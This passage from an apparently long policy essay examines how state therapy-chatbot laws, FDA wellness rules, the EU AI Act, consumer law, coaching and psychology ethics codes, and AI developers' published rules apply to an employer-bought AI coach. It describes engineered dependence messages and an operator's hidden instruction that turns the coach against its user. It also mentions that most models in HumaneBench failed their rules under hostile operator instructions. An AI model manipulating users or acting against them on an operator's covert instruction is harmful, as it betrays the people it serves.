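| Illinois | Offer or advertise therapy, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Claim that an AI system can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, or offer one "specifically programmed" to do so | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Rhode Island | Offer therapy through internet-based AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | No dollar amount |
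| Tennessee | Advertise or represent an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one | $5,000 per violation, and private lawsuits |
| Vermont | Offer mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study | The attorney general, and private lawsuits |
| Utah | Sell or share what users type, or use it to target advertisements | Up to $2,500 per violation |

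Tennessee's law, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is narrower than a ban. As Healthcare Law Insights explains, it restricts how companies present an AI system to the public. A chatbot that took someone through a course of therapy but never claimed to be a therapist would seem to comply.

### Whether "wellness" and "coaching" escape

The answer varies by state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" is a problem for coaching companies, because a person can improve without having been ill. A chatbot that helps people worry less or drink less could fall within the definition, whatever its makers call it. Helping Ana keep her promises probably doesn't, though the act leaves "behavioral health" undefined.

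Illinois exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are available to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. It is unclear whether a chatbot that holds personal conversations counts as "materials". The example coach may also not count as "available to the public", because only the staff of firms that buy it can use it. But the ban covers only services offered "to the public", so the same restriction might put the coach outside the ban.

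Nevada's definition is narrower. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), professional care must relate to diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illness or an emotional or behavioural disorder. A coach for disorganised people clearly falls outside that definition, unless its operator tells employers that it prevents depression. The bill's list of forbidden titles includes "therapist" and "counselor" but not "coach".

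The words "specifically programmed" also probably exclude general chatbots from the ban on purpose-built systems. One such chatbot agreed to act like a therapist in Slingshot AI's slides, but its developer hadn't built it for that purpose. The developer could still break the separate rule on claims, but only if it had knowingly caused the chatbot to make such claims.

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) defines mental health services as working through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and it defines a therapeutic decision as a final clinical determination about diagnosis or care. Read literally, the act would not cover a chatbot that comforts and advises people but never makes such a determination. A court might well reject that reading, since the act's stated purpose is to stop AI systems from delivering these services independently.

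The label on the product helps an operator in some states, but what the coach does in conversation matters too. Suppose Ana tells the coach that she dreads her next review. The coach could help her prepare for it, which is ordinary coaching. It could also lead her through several weeks of exercises to reduce the dread, and in Illinois that begins to look like therapy. The operator should decide beforehand where the coach will stop and whom it will suggest users talk to instead.

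The Illinois act also defines consent in a way that would suit a standard of legitimacy well. Consent must be specific, informed and revocable. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count, nor does an agreement the company obtained by deception. But the definition applies only to clients whose therapist wants to use AI on a recorded session, for example to transcribe it. Illinois gives Ana no similar protection when software tries to change how she lives.

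Utah's approach suits coaching better than a ban does. According to Moen, a mental health chatbot in Utah must disclose that it is an AI before someone first uses it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. An operator that files a safety policy gains a defence if the state takes action against it. These rules protect users from some of the worst commercial practices, but an AI coach could follow all of them and still flatter a user every morning.

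A larger group of laws covers companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine follow in 2027. The laws commonly require operators to tell people that they are talking to an AI, respond properly to a crisis, protect minors and avoid posing as a licensed professional. Most cover only chatbots with humanlike features, so a plain planning tool should fall outside them. A coach with a warm personality that says "I'm proud of you" is harder to distinguish from a companion app.

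### California's veto and the argument over bans

California nearly joined the states with bans. Senate Bill 903 would have stopped companies from offering therapy through a companion chatbot, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. Under the bill, licensed professionals could have used AI only in supporting roles. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed its final votes 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

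Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that Newsom thought the restrictions were too broad. For example, he objected to requiring a professional to directly approve routine screening results. On the same day, he signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed clinicians and extends California's medical confidentiality law to health care chatbots.

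He also signed SB 947, which bears directly on coaches bought by employers. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff, and restricts automated analysis of staff behaviour. If Ana worked in California and her firm used the coach's count of overdue tasks to decide whom to discipline, this law would matter more to her than any law on therapy.

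Supporters of bans worry about harm when nobody qualified is involved. In *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, So (2026) reports that Le Ondra Clark Harvey of the California Behavioral Health Association warned that chatbots could give people wrong information and mishandle crises. The Therabot trial, in which staff had to step in repeatedly, gives this some support. Senator Padilla's office explained the principle behind the bill by saying that AI can be a professional's tool, but "it cannot be the professional itself." Licensing also gives clients somewhere to complain, and a regulator can revoke a licence.

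The main objection is that many people can't see a professional. Robert Boykin of TechNet, which represents technology companies, told the Associated Press that every county in California is short of behavioural health workers, and that the bill would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may be denying its residents a safe and effective new treatment. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since pooled trials of therapy chatbots have found only small benefits.

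Bans also most affect companies that are open about what their product is for. Someone in Nevada who can't sign up for a purpose-built therapy chatbot can still use a general one, which nobody will have tested as a treatment. A strict ban is therefore likely to move some users from specialised products to general ones, and to encourage makers of specialised products to call them wellness apps.

Forbidding companies to present software as a therapist is easy to defend, because users lose only a false belief. Banning the service itself is reasonable for people in serious danger, but it seems too broad for someone with mild anxiety who would otherwise get no help, provided that a good trial shows the product works. Vermont makes exceptions for approved research and for products authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that professionals prescribe or recommend. The Illinois act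 has no research exception, though a later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed one. Without trials, legislators will find it hard to learn whether they have banned something useful.

### Medical device or wellness product

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under the FDA's general wellness guidance, revised in January 2026, a general wellness product must be low-risk, and its maker may claim only that it supports general health or, within limits, that it helps people live well with a chronic condition or reduce their risk of one through healthy habits.

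The guidance counts claims about managing stress, concentrating, multitasking and making decisions as general wellness. A coach that promises to make people more organised clearly fits that category. If its operator promised to treat the disorganisation that comes with ADHD, the same software could become a medical device, and the operator would need evidence that it was safe and effective.

The FDA infers what a maker intends largely from what the maker says, so companies choose labels such as Ash's "consumer wellbeing app" carefully. The agency had not authorised any mental health devices based on generative AI when its advisers met to discuss them in November 2025.

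This distinction makes sense for an agency whose job is to stop dangerous or useless treatments, but it means the products that affect ordinary life most get the least scrutiny. A company may have to run a trial before it offers a product meant to reduce panic attacks, but not before it offers one meant to make a whole workforce more conscientious.

### European law

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any US law to regulating how a system changes people. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if all of the following hold:

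- the technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect
- it does so by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision
- she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

A second prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

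The final text is wider than the draft that Franklin and colleagues discussed, which covered only subliminal techniques, but it still fits the example coach poorly. Opening an app once more because of an "I missed you" message is not significant harm, and loneliness by itself is not on the list of vulnerabilities. A regulator would need to show that such messages had together caused significant harm, for instance by drawing users away from other people.

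The European Commission's guidelines on these prohibitions, published in February 2025, give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life and get them to stop smoking. The Commission doesn't consider the chatbot likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it, provided the chatbot isn't secretly influencing anything beyond healthy habits.

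This is probably the right reading of Article 5. But a smoker might agree to talk to a chatbot and later learn that it had influenced her by means she couldn't perceive. Even if she was glad to have quit, she could reasonably object that she had no chance to refuse the method. The same technique might be legitimate if she had knowingly chosen it for a fixed period, as some people choose hypnosis, yet the Commission's reasoning would be the same in both cases.

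The Act also prohibits employers from using AI to infer employees' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The guidelines treat the content of written text as outside this rule, so this rule does not stop the example coach from inferring Ana's emotions from what she types. If the operator added a voice mode that detected when she sounded stressed, it could break the law.

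European consumer law has a lower threshold for harm. *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (Sax, 2021) applies the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive to for-profit health apps. The directive prohibits misleading practices, and Sax looks at two that are common in such apps: advertisements that resemble health advice, and free services that obscure their commercial purpose. The directive also prohibits aggressive practices, including undue influence. A trader exerts undue influence when it exploits a position of power to pressure a consumer, even without threats, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision.

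Sax applies the concept of undue influence to manipulation in health apps. An app that has tracked someone for a year has data on when she is discouraged and what has moved her before, which gives it something like a position of power. A practice need only be likely to lead the average consumer to a commercial decision she would not otherwise have made; no one has to prove significant harm. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. An app that tells a private subscriber "I missed you" is therefore at least plausibly open to challenge. The law also sets a stricter test for practices aimed at vulnerable groups, and Sax considers whether the average user of a health app belongs to one.

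Ana may get no benefit from the directive, which protects people acting outside their trade or profession. She uses the coach for her job, under a contract between two companies. She may therefore have the weakest claim of the users, although she is the least able to cancel.

A Digital Fairness Act could help other users by dealing with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission consulted on one in 2025, but no such act binds operators yet. In California, Newsom signed a law in September, AB 1709, that prohibits addictive features on certain platforms for users under 16, according to WilmerHale, but adult users of habit apps get no comparable protection there.

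### What coaches and psychologists require of themselves

Professional bodies have long dealt with the problem of one person receiving coaching while another pays for it, which legislators have mostly ignored. The International Coaching Federation (ICF) calls the payer the sponsor. Under its code of ethics, before starting, a coach must make sure that the client and sponsor both understand what the coaching involves, who is responsible for what, and which information will pass between them. The coach must also deal openly with conflicts of interest, and either party may end the arrangement.

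Coaches often agree on these terms in a three-way meeting. Ana, her manager and a human coach might agree that the coaching will cover missed deadlines, that Ana may raise anything she likes, and that the firm will learn only how many sessions she attended. If the manager later phoned to ask the coach to stop suggesting lighter workloads, the coach would have to refuse or tell Ana.

The example coach's operator received such a request in April and quietly added a line to the system instructions. The operator also sends the employer a monthly count of overdue tasks. A credentialed coach who did the same without telling the client would struggle to defend it before an ethics committee.

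The ICF has also published an AI coaching framework, under which a coaching system should show many of the abilities expected of a human coach, such as making a clear agreement and helping clients find their own answers, and meet requirements for testing, privacy and security. Operators don't have to follow it, but a buyer can make compliance a condition of the contract. An assessor can also read twenty of the system's conversations against the framework and check, for example, whether it revisits the original agreement when the user's situation changes.

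Psychologists who work through an organisation have similar duties under the American Psychological Association's ethics code. They must explain beforehand who the client is, what the service is for, how the results will probably be used and who will see them. The code binds individual psychologists, not software companies. But a psychologist the operator employs to design its coaching is still responsible for her own part in it, so an assessor should find out whether she has approved the employer's report.

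In November 2025 the association also issued a health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps. It advises people not to substitute them for a qualified professional and urges developers to prevent unhealthy dependence and protect users' data. The advisory is useful because it covers products that call themselves wellness apps, which is how many of them avoid the state laws and FDA regulation.

### AI developers' own rules

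Most operators build on another company's language model, and the developers of these models publish rules for the models' behavior. Two of the best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Both give an operator's instructions more weight than a user's in many matters. An operator may restrict the subjects a model discusses, give it a personality and assign it a narrow task.

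Anthropic and OpenAI both limit what an operator can do to users. Under Anthropic's constitution, operators may adjust or restrict Claude's help but may not turn Claude against the users it is talking to, and Claude should not psychologically manipulate users against their own interests. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can seek help elsewhere. OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users, and in October 2025 it added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

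Anthropic's rule on dependence is closest to endorsement. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their real interest, and acceptable reliance is the kind a person would endorse on reflection. Ana's calendar reminders would meet that test, but a love of daily check-ins that the operator engineered probably wouldn't, although a model seeing one conversation at a time would have trouble telling the two apart.

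These rules would improve the example coach's behaviour after April. When Ana's colleague writes that she is doing the work of two people, the operator's instruction to focus on personal effectiveness might legitimately limit the coach to advice about routines. But under Anthropic's constitution, the coach ought to tell her that it can't advise on her workload here, so she can take the matter to her manager or a friend.

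Published rules describe a developer's aims, and a model may fall short of them, as most models in HumaneBench did under a hostile instruction. The rules also apply only to what the model writes, so they won't stop a simple scheduling program from sending "I missed you".

### Lawful, and against Ana's wishes

Suppose the operator revises the coach on legal advice. It calls the product a productivity coach, tells users that they are talking to an AI and refers anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis line. It makes no claims about illness, sells no data, stops the coach from saying "I missed you" and gives the employer only the number of active users. The coach would probably meet the requirements of every state on Ruder's list, the FDA and the EU.

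But the planning score still leaves out Ana's January form, and she ends up contentedly planning the Saturdays she had put off limits. Nobody has treated her for anything, deceived her or done her significant harm. A regulator would not take up a complaint from her, even though the operator has brought about a change she had refused in writing.

A law against this would be hard to write, because a general duty to respect what each user wants would cover every step counter and language app, and inspectors can't check how people spend their Saturdays. But the operator can take on the duty voluntarily by writing the January form into its contract with the employer and telling users that the coach will keep to what they put there. If it then ignored the form, it would break the contract and might also deceive its users. The Federal Trade Commission alleged roughly that kind of deception over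 BetterHelp's privacy promises. Ana can't demand the clause because she isn't a party to the contract, but her employer can demand it before signing.
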